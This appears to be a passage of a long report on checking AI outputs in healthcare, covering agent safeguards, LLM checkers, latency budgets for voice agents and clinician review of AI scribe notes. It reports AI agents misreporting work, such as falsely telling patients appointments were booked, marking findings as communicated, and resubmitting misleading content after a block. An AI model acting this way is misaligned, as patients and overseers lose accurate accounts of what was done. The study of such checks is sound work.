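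In one case, a CT scan unexpectedly showed a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the treating doctors. An X-ray report from the day before mentioned a phone call about a different finding, fluid around the lung. GLM-5.3 correctly recorded the clot as not communicated, but it also listed the fluid in the CT summary as communicated. This could have led a reader to think the doctors already knew the CT results. A rule blocked the summary because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot in person.

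A separate program that used no language model compared the completed actions with the radiologists' reference answers. High-severity errors were those that could have had immediate consequences for the patient. The program also classed each block as justified if the blocked action would have contradicted the reference answer, and as unnecessary if not.

| Protection | Attempts with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Justified blocks |
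|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| Permissions, rules and LLM checker | 13.2% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

The two safeguards together prevented about a third of the high-severity errors, a reduction of 6.2 percentage points (plausible range 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone was less certain and could have been zero. These figures are averages across the six models, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. The study was too small to show an effect for any single model.

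With both safeguards, 404 of the 595 blocks were unnecessary. Each level of protection covered 546 attempts, so the reduction amounts to roughly 34 fewer attempts with a high-severity error. That is about 12 unnecessary blocks for each attempt that avoided such an error. The agents still completed their tasks about as often as before, because they could revise a blocked action and try again. With rules alone, half of the unnecessary blocks came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about status that the researchers had not written a test for. A developer could probably remove many of these blocks by writing more tests.

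Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made high-severity errors in 7.3% of attempts, the lowest rate of the models tested. The rules blocked it 35 times, and only four of those blocks were justified. This fits the calculation above, in which a checker has fewer real errors to find when the writer is better. The pattern was not consistent, though. With both safeguards, GPT-6.1-Sol had even fewer justified blocks than Claude, but they made up a larger share of its total. The choice of model also mattered more than the safeguards, since GLM-5.3 made high-severity errors in 27.1% of attempts without any.

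A justified block did not always lead to a correct record. In 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block, the agent still made a high-severity error. Sometimes it removed only the statement that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

When the records contained a misleading document, 17.4% of attempts ended in a high-severity error even with both safeguards. The agents opened the document in 83% of attempts, equally often whether or not they made an error, and 58% of their erroneous statements cited it as the source. A rule can confirm that a transfer letter exists and belongs to the right patient, but not that it names the correct lung.

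The study used invented German-language records, so its error rates do not apply directly to a working hospital. No radiologists checked how the program scored the agents' work. The comparison between levels of protection is more informative, because each agent handled the same cases under all three levels.

### What repeated rounds of checking gain

If one check leaves errors behind, a developer may want to check and revise again. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) at Optum, a large US health services company, tried this with SOAP notes from 250 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. One set of notes came from a version of Google's Gemma 3 that the researchers had trained further and that is small enough to run on a single desktop-class computer. The other set came from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

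A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked both sets of notes. It split each section into claims and compared them with the transcript, checked whether the note covered the important facts, and scored how well the sections fitted together. It also graded the severity of unsupported claims. A note passed if it scored at least 90% for both accuracy and completeness, reached a minimum score for structure, and contained no critical unsupported claim. Otherwise it went back to its writer with a list of faults.

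The table shows the share of notes the checker accepted, counting the first draft as one round. The researchers allowed GPT-4.1 only three.

| Rounds allowed | Small model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 79.2% | not tested |
| 5 | 83.2% | not tested |

The first revision raised the small model's acceptance by 39 points, the second by nine, and the next two by only four each. Acceptance was still rising at the fifth round, so the study does not show where it would have stopped. Over the five rounds, critical unsupported claims fell from 26 to six and completeness rose by 12.7 points, but the structure score fell slightly, from 0.803 to 0.777. Although the checker could flag facts in the wrong section, the small model still could not arrange them properly.

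Revision also created new faults. When the small model rewrote a whole note to add a missing fact, it sometimes copied parts of the plan into the assessment. Telling it to leave the good sections alone did not work well enough, so the researchers had the software replace only the faulty sections. Any developer who lets a model correct a note could use the same precaution.

A note can pass the checker without being good, because the same checker guided the revisions and was also used to judge whether they were good enough. The synthetic conversations came with reference notes, which the checker did not see during revision. Of the small model's 183 notes that went through more than one round, the checker scored 176 as more complete, but 165 became less similar to the reference notes. The checker looked for every fact on its list, whereas the reference notes were more selective, and only 32.4%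 of them passed when run through the checker.

A model that revises its notes until they pass a checker may make them longer, the same problem Yazdany complained about in the scribe's patient histories. A team can detect this by tracking something the checker does not score, such as note length or how much text doctors delete.

### Checking clinical reasoning

Checking a diagnosis is harder than deciding whether a patient said Prozac or Lexapro, which takes attention but little medical knowledge. In the talk written up by AI Engineer, Asawa compares the problem with Sudoku. A Sudoku can be difficult to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by making sure no number repeats in a row, column or box. Clinical reasoning has no such simple check, so a model that could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones may need much of the ability required to produce right ones.

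If a decision support tool answers that the man with a fever ten days after chemotherapy does not have febrile neutropenia, a checker can easily confirm that the blood count in the answer matches the one in his record. To confirm the conclusion, it must also check whether that count is recent enough, whether a newer one exists and how the guidelines apply to him, which is nearly all the work of answering the question. If the checker could do that work more reliably than the first model, the developer might as well use it to answer the question instead.

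Two equally able models can still catch each other's errors if they make different ones. Eminovic and colleagues chose a checker from a different model family than the agent they used in development, because related models may miss the same errors. But a different model can't help much if the same document misleads it too. When the researchers replaced their checker with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, errors did not fall further. The new checker blocked 135 actions instead of 240, and a similar share of those blocks were justified. This was a single run with two agents, so a moderate benefit is still possible, but better information may help more than a better checker. In the collapsed lung case, for example, the hospital's own report named the correct side.

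Abridge instead gives its LLM judges an answer key. For each real case, two physicians independently list what a good answer should contain, a third combines their lists into a rubric, and a fourth clinician checks the result. An LLM judge then compares the tool's answer with the rubric. The physicians have already done the reasoning, so the judge only has to check whether the answer contains it. Other judges assess safety, tone and how the tool handles hostile or out-of-scope requests.

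Abridge's *How We Evaluate Clinical Decision Support for Enterprise Readiness* (2026) reports more than 1,000 rubrics. It also reports a score of 99.5% on a separate safety test of more than 1,000 cases, which looks for errors such as wrong drugs and missed critical diagnoses. Clinicians review the cases that the test flags. Unless they also review a sample of the rest, the score could miss dangerous answers that the judge passed.

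Developers can use a rubric to test a tool before release, but they can't use one to check an answer during a visit, because no physician has written a rubric for that patient. A checker can still confirm the facts the answer relies on, make sure its citations exist, and look for known dangers such as a drug the patient is allergic to, but the doctor has to judge the rest.

### Correcting, flagging or blocking

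Automatic correction works best when the source contains the right answer and the change is small, as with Lexapro. The doctor loses no time and the fact stays in the note. Deletion removes errors more thoroughly but also discards more correct information. Mulakkayala and colleagues describe a sentence saying that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, when the source supports only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the prison term.

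Across all 916 repaired answers, deletion kept 64.3% of the text and rewriting kept 80.1%. According to one of the three LLM judges, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 91.4% to 65.3% with deletion and to 70.5% with rewriting. The judges agreed poorly about the size of the effect, but all three ranked deletion first. Nobody tested whether readers found the repaired answers useful. The system also edited 83.5% of the answers in which human annotators had found nothing wrong.

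Corrections need their own check. When Mulakkayala and colleagues had the system replace unsupported claims with text from the source, it once replaced a sentence about a restaurant's atmosphere with one about its confusing menu. The source supported the new sentence, but the reader lost the original point. The system checked each rewrite by rejecting any new number, date or name that was not in the source, then comparing the sentence with the source again. Only 913 of 1,686 proposed rewrites passed. In a clinical note, a similar rule could stop a correction from introducing a dose that nobody mentioned.

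Flagging leaves the claim in place and warns the doctor. It suits cases where the doctor knows something that isn't in the transcript, such as whether she listened to the patient's chest without saying so. Automatic deletion might remove a real finding in such cases. But flags take up the doctor's attention. The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence counts as one claim, the checker with the 5% false-alarm rate would raise nearly two warnings per note, three-quarters of them false. At 1%, it would raise about seven warnings in ten notes, three of them false. A developer could reduce the number further by flagging only claims that could do serious harm if wrong, such as those about doses and allergies.

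Blocking is easiest to justify when an output would take effect before anyone read it, such as when an agent marks a follow-up scan as done. Blocking also does less harm if another system can take over. When the small model could not get 62 notes accepted within three rounds, Fatehi and colleagues sent them to GPT-4.1. The checker then accepted 249 of the 250 notes, compared with 246 when GPT-4.1 wrote them all. However, the extra rounds of checking raised the estimated cost from about 12 to 20 cents per note.

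Without a fallback, a block can leave the user with nothing. In the case of the collapsed lung, the safeguards blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, each time unnecessarily. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without a high-severity error, but it never saved the summary the radiologists had requested.

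## Fitting the checks into the time a user can wait

An AI scribe can spend a minute checking its draft, but on a phone call even five seconds of silence would make many patients ask whether anyone was there. Before choosing which checks to run and when, a developer therefore has to know how long the user will wait.

### How long people wait

People leave very short gaps between turns in conversation. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers and colleagues studied ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken worldwide. In every language, speakers avoided both overlaps and silences, and each language's average gap was within 250 milliseconds (ms) of the mean for all ten. The most common gap is around 200 ms, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, although finding and preparing even one word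 takes more than 600 ms. People can reply this quickly because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 ms.

These figures describe people talking to people, so they don't show how long a patient will wait for a machine to reply. Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri (2026), in *Voice, Safety, and Latency*, put the limit at about 1.5 seconds. They are engineers at Hippocratic AI, which makes voice agents that phone patients. In their view, a three-second pause looks like thinking in a chatbot but feels awkward or rude on a call, even to someone who knows the caller is an AI. They cite no experiment for the 1.5 seconds, so it is best treated as a working figure from a company that handles many calls.

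Clinicians have complained about slow software for decades. In *Ten Commandments for Effective Clinical Decision Support* (2003), Bates and colleagues put speed first and aimed for screens that changed in under a second. A participant in the focus groups for *Implementation of multiple-domain covering computerized decision support systems in primary care* gave up on a tool because its alerts loaded too slowly. A doctor interviewed for *Exploring a Need for a Cardiometabolic Disease Staging System* said parts of a records system took two minutes to respond to a click. These individual complaints about older software don't establish a limit on how long users will wait. People can also keep waiting because they don't know whether anything is coming, as happened at Penda's clinics before the green checkmark was added.

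During a visit, a doctor can probably wait several seconds for an answer such as the one about febrile neutropenia. That is longer than a caller would wait, but much less time than a scribe has for a note.

### The budget for a phone call

Muppalla and colleagues divide the time between the patient's words and the agent's reply into five parts. The table gives the typical range for each.

| Part of the response | Fast | Slow |
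|---|---|---|
| Capturing and uploading the patient's speech | 30 ms | 150 ms |
| Turning the speech into text | 100 ms | 500 ms |
| Running the language model | 200 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Turning the reply into speech | 100 ms | 400 ms |
| Network and playback | 40 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 470 ms | 3,250 ms |

If every part is fast, 1,030 ms of the 1.5 seconds remain for checks. If every part is slow, the reply is 1,750 ms late before any check has run. The language model varies the most, but the other four parts can take a total of 1,250 ms, which would leave 250 ms for the model and all its checks.

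The table leaves out the time the software needs to decide that the patient has finished speaking. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a technical report from Hippocratic AI, include it in their formula:

time to first audio = detecting the end of speech + finishing the transcript + the model's first words + the first sound of the reply + playback

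A pause does not reliably show that someone has finished speaking. Muppalla and colleagues give the example of a patient who says "The thing is…", pauses, and then admits to not taking their medication. An agent that replies during the pause may miss the admission, while one that always waits longer uses up time it needs for the reply. An appointment-booking agent called CareConnect waits for 1.5 seconds of silence in its voice mode. This helps protect hesitant speakers from interruption, but it uses all the time Hippocratic AI allows for a reply before the software has begun to answer.

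The formula also includes only the time the model takes to produce its first words, because the software can start speaking while the model is still writing the rest. A check that has to read the whole reply delays the speech by its own running time plus the time the model takes to finish writing.

Hippocratic AI's product page *Polaris 5.0* gives its voice system's time to first audio as 1.5 seconds, down from 2.1 seconds for version 4.0. Version 5.0 therefore only just meets the company's limit, which version 4.0 missed. The company has since advertised 278 ms for Polaris 6 Ultra, a figure so much shorter that it may be for a different interval.

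Hippocratic AI makes room for checks partly by speeding up everything else. It sends every turn of a call to the same server, which reuses its earlier work on the conversation and processes only what is new. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that this cuts the time the model needs to process the text from about 450 ms to 25 ms, saving more than a quarter of the time budget. The software also drafts likely replies while the patient is still talking, and discards a draft if the patient's sentence ends differently than expected.

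### Adding up the checks

If checks run one after another, the user waits for the sum of their times:

wait = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Three checks that take 100, 200 and 400 ms add 700 ms. If they all start together and the reply has to wait for them all, the user waits only for the slowest:

wait = the largest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ

The same three checks now add 400 ms. A fourth that takes 300 ms would add no further delay, though the company would still pay to run it. But some checks can't start together. A check for signs of an emergency in the patient's words can run while the model writes its reply, but a check on the dose in that reply can't start until the model has written the dose.

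In a cascade, a small, fast check examines everything and passes only the uncertain cases to a larger, slower one. If e is the share it passes on, the average wait is

wait = t(small) + e × t(large)

Broyde and Joshi (2026), who work at Google Cloud, measured checks of both kinds in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*. They built a test of 1,000 AI-written messages for an invented health company. Four rules required the messages to leave out anything that identified a patient, use language a fifth grader could follow, avoid endorsing criticism of the clinic, and offer no diagnoses or drug advice. Half of the messages obeyed all four rules, and each of the others broke exactly one.

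The small checks were two encoders, compact language models that score a text without writing anything. They ran on a laptop to simulate a hospital's own server. The large check was an LLM judge accessed over the internet. The smaller encoder took 5.2 ms per message and the judge took 568.8 ms. If the smaller encoder checked every message and sent 10% of them to the judge, the average wait would be 5.2 + 0.10 × 568.8, or about 62 ms.

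Nine out of ten users would wait about 5 ms and the tenth would wait 574 ms, so the time budget for a phone call must allow for 574 ms rather than the average of 62 ms.

In the researchers' simulation, the smaller encoder needed to pass on 16.1% of messages and the larger one only 1.9%. The table shows the errors they reported. The average times for the two cascades come from applying the formula to their figures.

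| Checker | Average time | Violations missed, of 500 | Acceptable messages flagged, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller encoder | 5 ms | 37 | 19 |
| Larger encoder | 39 ms | 9 | 2 |
| LLM judge | 569 ms | 7 | 1 |
| Smaller encoder, then judge | 97 ms | 8 | 6 |
| Larger encoder, then judge | 50 ms | 3 | 0 |

Used alone, the smaller encoder was right on 94.4% of the messages, the larger one on 98.9% and the judge on 99.2%. The 0.3-point difference between the larger encoder and the judge could be due to chance. Although the larger encoder was more than seven times slower than the smaller one by itself, the cascade that used it was faster because it sent so few messages to the judge. Choosing the smaller encoder for its speed would have made the whole system slower and led to more errors.

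The accuracy of a cascade depends on which cases the small check sends to the judge. The versions in the table accepted messages that the encoder scored as very unlikely to break a rule, rejected those it scored as very likely to, and sent the rest to the judge. Broyde and Joshi also tried a simpler version, in which the judge reviewed only the messages that the larger encoder scored at 50% or above. That version missed 16 violations, more than either model did alone. Nine had scored below 50%, so the judge never received them. The encoder had caught the other seven, but the judge approved them.

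A cascade cannot correct an error when the small check is confident but wrong. In a separate test on medical ethics, the researchers removed telltale words such as "without" and "fake". The larger encoder, not yet trained for the task, fell from 88% accuracy to 80%, while the judge still scored 89%. The encoders in the table were trained on messages much like the test messages, and patients and clinicians write less tidily than a language model. Violations would also make up far less than half of real traffic.

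Simple pattern-matching can check some rules without a language model. On another set of texts, it found names, dates, record numbers and other identifying details with 98.5% accuracy in 0.05 ms.

### When one check is late

When blocking checks run at the same time, a reply has to wait for the slowest one, so replies can often be late even if the average check is fast. Suppose a reply waits for 30 checks, each of which is slow 1% of the time, and the delays are unrelated. All 30 will be on time in about 74% of cases (0.99³⁰), so the reply will be late 26% of the time. In a call with 20 replies, about five would come after an awkward pause. Keeping late replies down to 1% would require each check to be slow only about once in 3,000 runs. Checks that share a server tend to be slow together, which would make late replies less frequent than in this example.

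Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) built and tested CareConnect, the booking agent with the long silence threshold, in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*. Half of its responses took no more than 2.2 seconds, but one in ten took more than 4.2 seconds and one in a hundred more than 8.7. Speech recognition and speech generation added another 0.5 to 1.2 seconds. The researchers assume that a typical booking takes three requests, so if slow responses occur independently, about 27% of bookings would include at least one wait of more than 4.2 seconds. A team looking only at the median would not expect this. The delays may be acceptable in a text chat, where people are used to waiting.

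A developer can limit the delay by setting a deadline, for example by sending the reply after 400 ms and letting any unfinished checks continue in the background. But a long, complicated statement from a patient may slow a check, and the reply would then go out before the checks that matter most had finished. When the unfinished check concerns a dose, the agent would do better to say that it needs a moment, as a pharmacist might, or to transfer the call.

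### Hippocratic AI's 31 models

Hippocratic AI tries to combine many checks with a quick reply. Muppalla explains in *200 Million Patient Interactions Later* (2026) that each call uses 31 models. Only the central model talks to the patient, while the other 30 specialize in subjects such as medications, laboratory results and scheduling. (In its notes on benchmarks, Hippocratic AI counts 31 models in addition to the main one.)

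Suppose a patient mentions taking ibuprofen. The specialists all receive the transcript at the same time, and each first checks quickly whether the remark concerns its subject. The scheduling specialist finds nothing relevant and stops. The medication specialist sends information about ibuprofen to the central model, which combines it with the earlier conversation and the purpose of the call, then replies.

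Dropping out saves computing and makes late replies less likely. If only three of the 30 specialists go on to do slow work, the chance that at least one is late falls from 26% to about 3%, provided the relevance checks are almost never late. But a specialist may drop out when it should not. A patient who says "I've been having one of my sister's little white ones at night" has mentioned a medication without using any word for it. If the medication specialist drops out, the central model will reply without its help, and the reply may sound normal.

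In the second part of their article, Muppalla and colleagues divide the specialists that supervise the conversation into two groups. Some run blocking checks ("hard gates"), which stop an unsafe reply, such as wrong guidance about a medication, before the patient hears it. Others run background checks and step in on a later turn. Background checks don't make the patient wait, so the company can add as many as it can afford to run.

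Mukherjee and colleagues found that in 0.49% of the scheduling interactions they audited, the agent told a patient it had booked an appointment when it had not. The rate fell to 0.13% with a checker that compares the agent's claims with the scheduling system during the call. Other models found the remaining false bookings within minutes of the call, early enough for staff to phone the patient and correct the error. At 10,000 scheduling calls a day, a volume Muppalla uses as an example, the live checker would reduce the number of patients needing such a call from 49 to 13. These are the company's own figures, and the claim that the later check found every remaining error depends on how reliable the audit was.

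Hippocratic AI fills in forms in a similar way. During the call, the software uses only the most recent part of the conversation to identify which question the patient is answering and record the answer. Afterwards, a second process reads the whole transcript and can find answers that the patient gave before being asked or changed later. In two audits, human reviewers corrected 0.12% and 0.17% of the fields.

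For details where a small error matters, such as medication names and phone numbers, the agent reads the answer back and asks the patient to confirm it. In a recorded call that Muppalla played, a patient gave a reading as "121 over 45, 91". The agent repeated this as a blood pressure of 121/45 and a heart rate of 91, and asked if that was right. Asking takes several seconds, far longer than most automatic checks, but the patient hears a sensible question instead of silence. Confirming everything would soon become tiresome, so this works only for a few important details.

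The thirty specialists all depend on the same transcript, so they offer less protection than thirty independent checks would. The company found that many apparent reasoning errors began as transcription errors, such as the Spanish "sí" becoming the letter C. It therefore added a check on the transcript. When a reply appears to be a single word, another model considers similar-sounding words, such as "no" and "now" or "five" and "fine", and picks the one that best fits the conversation. This adds 100 ms, but only after one-word replies, and it reduced errors in them from 2.4% to 0.2%. The check seems worth the delay, since a wrong "no" can mislead every model that reads it.

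The full system appears to be much more accurate than the main model alone. Mukherjee and colleagues report error rates on medications of 3.1% for the main model and 0.01% for the full system. The alternative is a single model that takes in speech and produces speech directly, with no transcript for other models to read. Hippocratic AI describes such models as faster but usually less accurate on clinical tasks. The company sells the slower kind, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

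### Cheap triggers and smaller models

Abridge saves time and money by starting its expensive processing only when the conversation requires it. During a visit, a doctor might say she wants a heart scan, and the software prepares the order for her to sign. In the talk written up by AI Engineer, Asawa says running the full process every few seconds would waste computing power, since most of a conversation contains no orders.

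The software instead begins with fast checks that take little compute and look for signs that the doctor has mentioned an order. If they find any, a larger model looks for the matching entry in the health system's catalog of approved orders. This is harder than noticing the order, because a catalog may list several kinds of heart scan. The match can take a while without harming anyone, because the order has to wait for the doctor's signature anyway.

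If the quick checks miss an order, the larger model is never run on it. The doctor might say "let's have a look at how that heart is pumping" and assume that the software has prepared the scan. A team can find these misses only by also reviewing what the quick checks did not flag.

Before CareConnect runs its language model, fixed rules search the patient's message for phrases that suggest an emergency or a request for medical advice. If the patient mentions chest pain, the software skips the model and immediately sends a prepared instruction to get emergency help, so the most urgent messages get the fastest answers. CareConnect handled 144 of 150 safety scenarios correctly. The rules cover English and Arabic, but no list of phrases can include every way a frightened person might describe a heart attack, so a developer would still want a slower check to run after them.

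Smaller specialized models can also reduce the wait. Abridge divides note-writing into narrower tasks and trains smaller models for them, sometimes one for a single section. A model that only writes the medical history needs less general ability than one that writes the whole note, so it can be cheaper and faster. But the sections could then disagree, for example if the history says the patient has stopped a drug and the plan continues it. Comparing the finished sections would catch this but use up some of the time saved.

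Hippocratic AI has shrunk its main model instead. For version 4.0, the company took a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), removed layers that contributed little, and retrained the remaining 300 billion. In the slowest 1% of cases, the time to produce each token fell from 267 to 118 ms. Mukherjee and colleagues say the smaller model performs as well as the original, but their speed comparison includes no test scores to support this.

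### What a few more seconds can buy

When the user can wait, a developer can run checks that would be too slow for a call. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for errors in clinical notes. Two models independently decide whether a note contains an error. If they disagree, a third reads their reasoning and stated confidence, then decides. The system repeats this procedure to find the sentence with the error, and a final model rewrites that sentence.

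The researchers tested it on MEDEC, a public collection of clinical texts that are either correct or contain one error. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model, a single request took 1.61 seconds per note and the full system took 6.99. The full system correctly judged whether a note contained an error 71.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the single request, and its accuracy in locating the error was 60.9%, compared with 41.5%.

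The paper's table of running times lists a gain of 96.1% beside these figures, but that number matches the result for a different set of notes. On MEDEC, the average improvement across all measures was 35.6%. Even with the extra time, the system misjudged more than a quarter of the notes. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and a single request to a current one might do better than the whole system did.

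The system needed the third model only when the first two disagreed, which kept the delay down. They disagreed in 11.6% of decisions about whether there was an error and 31.9% of decisions about where it was. Adding a second model to revise the correction made the results much worse. On one measure of similarity to the reference text, the score fell from 0.537 to 0.367.

Seven seconds is nearly five times the limit for a phone call, but it would hardly matter for a draft that the doctor opens a minute later. A doctor who asks a question during a visit may accept a seven-second wait if the screen shows that the software is working, though probably not for every question.

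### What a check has to stop before release

A background check is safe only if its correction arrives before anyone acts on the error and can still undo the harm. If the system wrongly tells a patient that an appointment is booked for next month, both conditions are usually met, because the patient has lost nothing yet and staff can phone to arrange a real appointment. If the supposed appointment is at eight the next morning and the call goes to voicemail, the patient may travel to the clinic for nothing or miss urgent care.

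Advice about a dose needs a blocking check, because a patient given the wrong dose could take the tablets as soon as the call ends. Anything that reveals private information also needs one. If the agent tells the wrong person about a patient's diagnosis, a later correction can't undo the disclosure, so the agent must confirm who is on the phone before mentioning it.

Many errors during a call fall between these cases. Suppose the agent tells the retired teacher with misty vision that some blurring is normal, and a background check then detects a possible infection. If the call is still going, the agent can correct itself on its next turn and transfer him to a nurse. He is falsely reassured for a few seconds and may trust the agent a little less, but he gets help.

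If the patient mentioned the mist at the very end, he may have hung up before the background check finished. Background checks therefore protect patients least in the last turn of a call. A developer could have the agent wait to say goodbye until every check has finished, since a pause of two or three seconds does less harm there than mid-conversation. If a check still finds a problem after the call, someone has to phone the patient back, on the same day if he may have an eye infection.

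For the man with a fever after chemotherapy, a wrong "no" is more dangerous than a wrong "yes", so the software should finish its checks before answering "no". It can show his latest blood count and its date immediately, because they are quick to find and the doctor can consider them while the software finishes.

An AI scribe can usually finish all its checks before the doctor opens the draft, and it should. If a background check changes a sentence after she has read it, she may sign a note whose final wording she has never seen. Any late correction should appear as a suggestion for her to accept or reject.

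## Designing the review by the clinician

The person who signs an AI output has to do any checking that the software doesn't. For an AI scribe's note, that person is the doctor, whom the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls the "final filter" for AI output. Official guidance relies heavily on the doctor's review. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents agree most clearly that clinicians need to verify what the scribe writes. One document says the clinician should confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". To confirm that a note is complete, a doctor has to remember the whole visit and notice what the draft lacks, often with only a few minutes before the next patient.

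### What a draft saves

A simple account shows whether a draft saves the doctor any time:

time saved = writing time avoided − (reading time + checking time + editing time)

Suppose a doctor takes six minutes to write a note herself and reads 200 words a minute. A scribe gives her a 300-word draft. The developer, worried about errors, then releases a more careful version of the scribe, which produces a 500-word draft. It attaches phrases such as "patient appears to report" to eight doubtful statements. She spends 15 seconds checking each statement and then has to delete the phrase.

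| Minutes per note | Short draft | Longer, qualified draft |
|---|---|---|
| Writing avoided | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reading | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Editing | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Time saved | 2.5 | 0 |

Over 20 visits, the short draft saves the clinician 50 minutes, while the longer one saves her no time, even if it contains fewer errors. She could save two minutes per note by ignoring the qualifications in the longer draft, but then they wouldn't protect anyone.

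Few researchers have measured how much time editing takes. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and other health care, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who takes six minutes to write a note would save 90 seconds, while one who takes four would lose time. In another simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, note-writing took up 36.3% of the visit without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one, but the visits did not become significantly shorter.

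How much writing an AI scribe saves physicians also depends on who wrote the notes before. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which physicians typed more and spent longer in the notes with an AI scribe than with a human one. The human scribes had already spared them much of the writing.

Replies to patients' messages are shorter than notes, so a draft saves less writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies by primary care physicians. Those with access to AI drafts spent more time reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. Its main finding was that AI mistakes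 can make writing to patients take longer.

### Time and exhaustion in the scribe trials

The 24-week trial tested Abridge's scribe with 66 practitioners at UW Health in Wisconsin. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but starts at a randomly assigned time. One group started in week 1, another in week 7 and the last in week 13, so the researchers could compare periods with and without the scribe.

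Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives the main results as a 20% reduction in burnout, 21 fewer minutes a day in notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction in work outside working hours shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant, while the saving in note time remained at about 20 minutes. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the AI scribe and 35.4% with it. More practitioners also reported high professional fulfillment with the scribe, but Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the overall gain in fulfillment was not significant.

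None of the trial's 12 main outcomes concerned errors in the signed notes. A language model separately scored 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.99 out of 5 for comprehensibility and 4.44 for accuracy. The accuracy scores varied far more from note to note, so a reader could not judge whether a note was accurate from how clearly it was written. The scores also don't show how many mistakes the practitioners corrected before signing.

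Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or neither for two months (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the control group. Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effect on notes written with a scribe may have been larger.

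To measure errors, the UCLA researchers relied on a survey of physicians, who reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey would miss any they overlooked before signing.

Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomly assigned 160 clinicians at an academic medical center to try two scribes in different orders. Clinicians spent 3.19 fewer minutes a day in notes with one scribe than with the other, and were more satisfied with it. Burnout scores fell with both, but the trial had no group without a scribe, so other causes may explain part of the fall. The researchers did not measure errors.

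Exhaustion can fall even when a tool saves almost no time. At UCLA, physicians with DAX saved no measurable time, yet their task load fell by about 40 points on a 400-point scale and exhaustion by 0.32 on a four-point scale. Both reductions were slightly larger than with Nabla, which did save time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* covers a 2026 study that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, concluded that the time savings were too modest to fully explain the lower burnout found in earlier studies.

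One explanation is that correcting a draft is less tiring than composing a note from memory. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, ten participants described less mental strain and more attention to the patient. Another is that some doctors feel relieved because they check the drafts less than they should. These trials cannot distinguish between the two explanations because none compared the errors in the drafts with those left in the signed notes. Participants also knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers about exhaustion. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence on time savings as low in certainty, with a plausible range that includes no saving.

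### How many errors clinicians catch

The clearest test of review used messages to patients instead of notes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a planted factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of them called the AI drafts trustworthy. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

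This was a small simulation, and the physicians did not know the patients. A doctor who had treated someone for years might have caught more mistakes. The experiment also had no group that wrote replies unaided, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the physicians would have made on their own.

In a study at NYU Langone Health, residents, who are doctors in training, edited drafts of hospital-stay summaries written by either a physician or a language model. The study covered 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that the AI drafts were 25% longer, but the residents made over 20% fewer edits to them. Senior doctors judged the edited versions equal in overall quality. Those that started as AI drafts were more complete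 but contained more unsupported claims, most of them minor.

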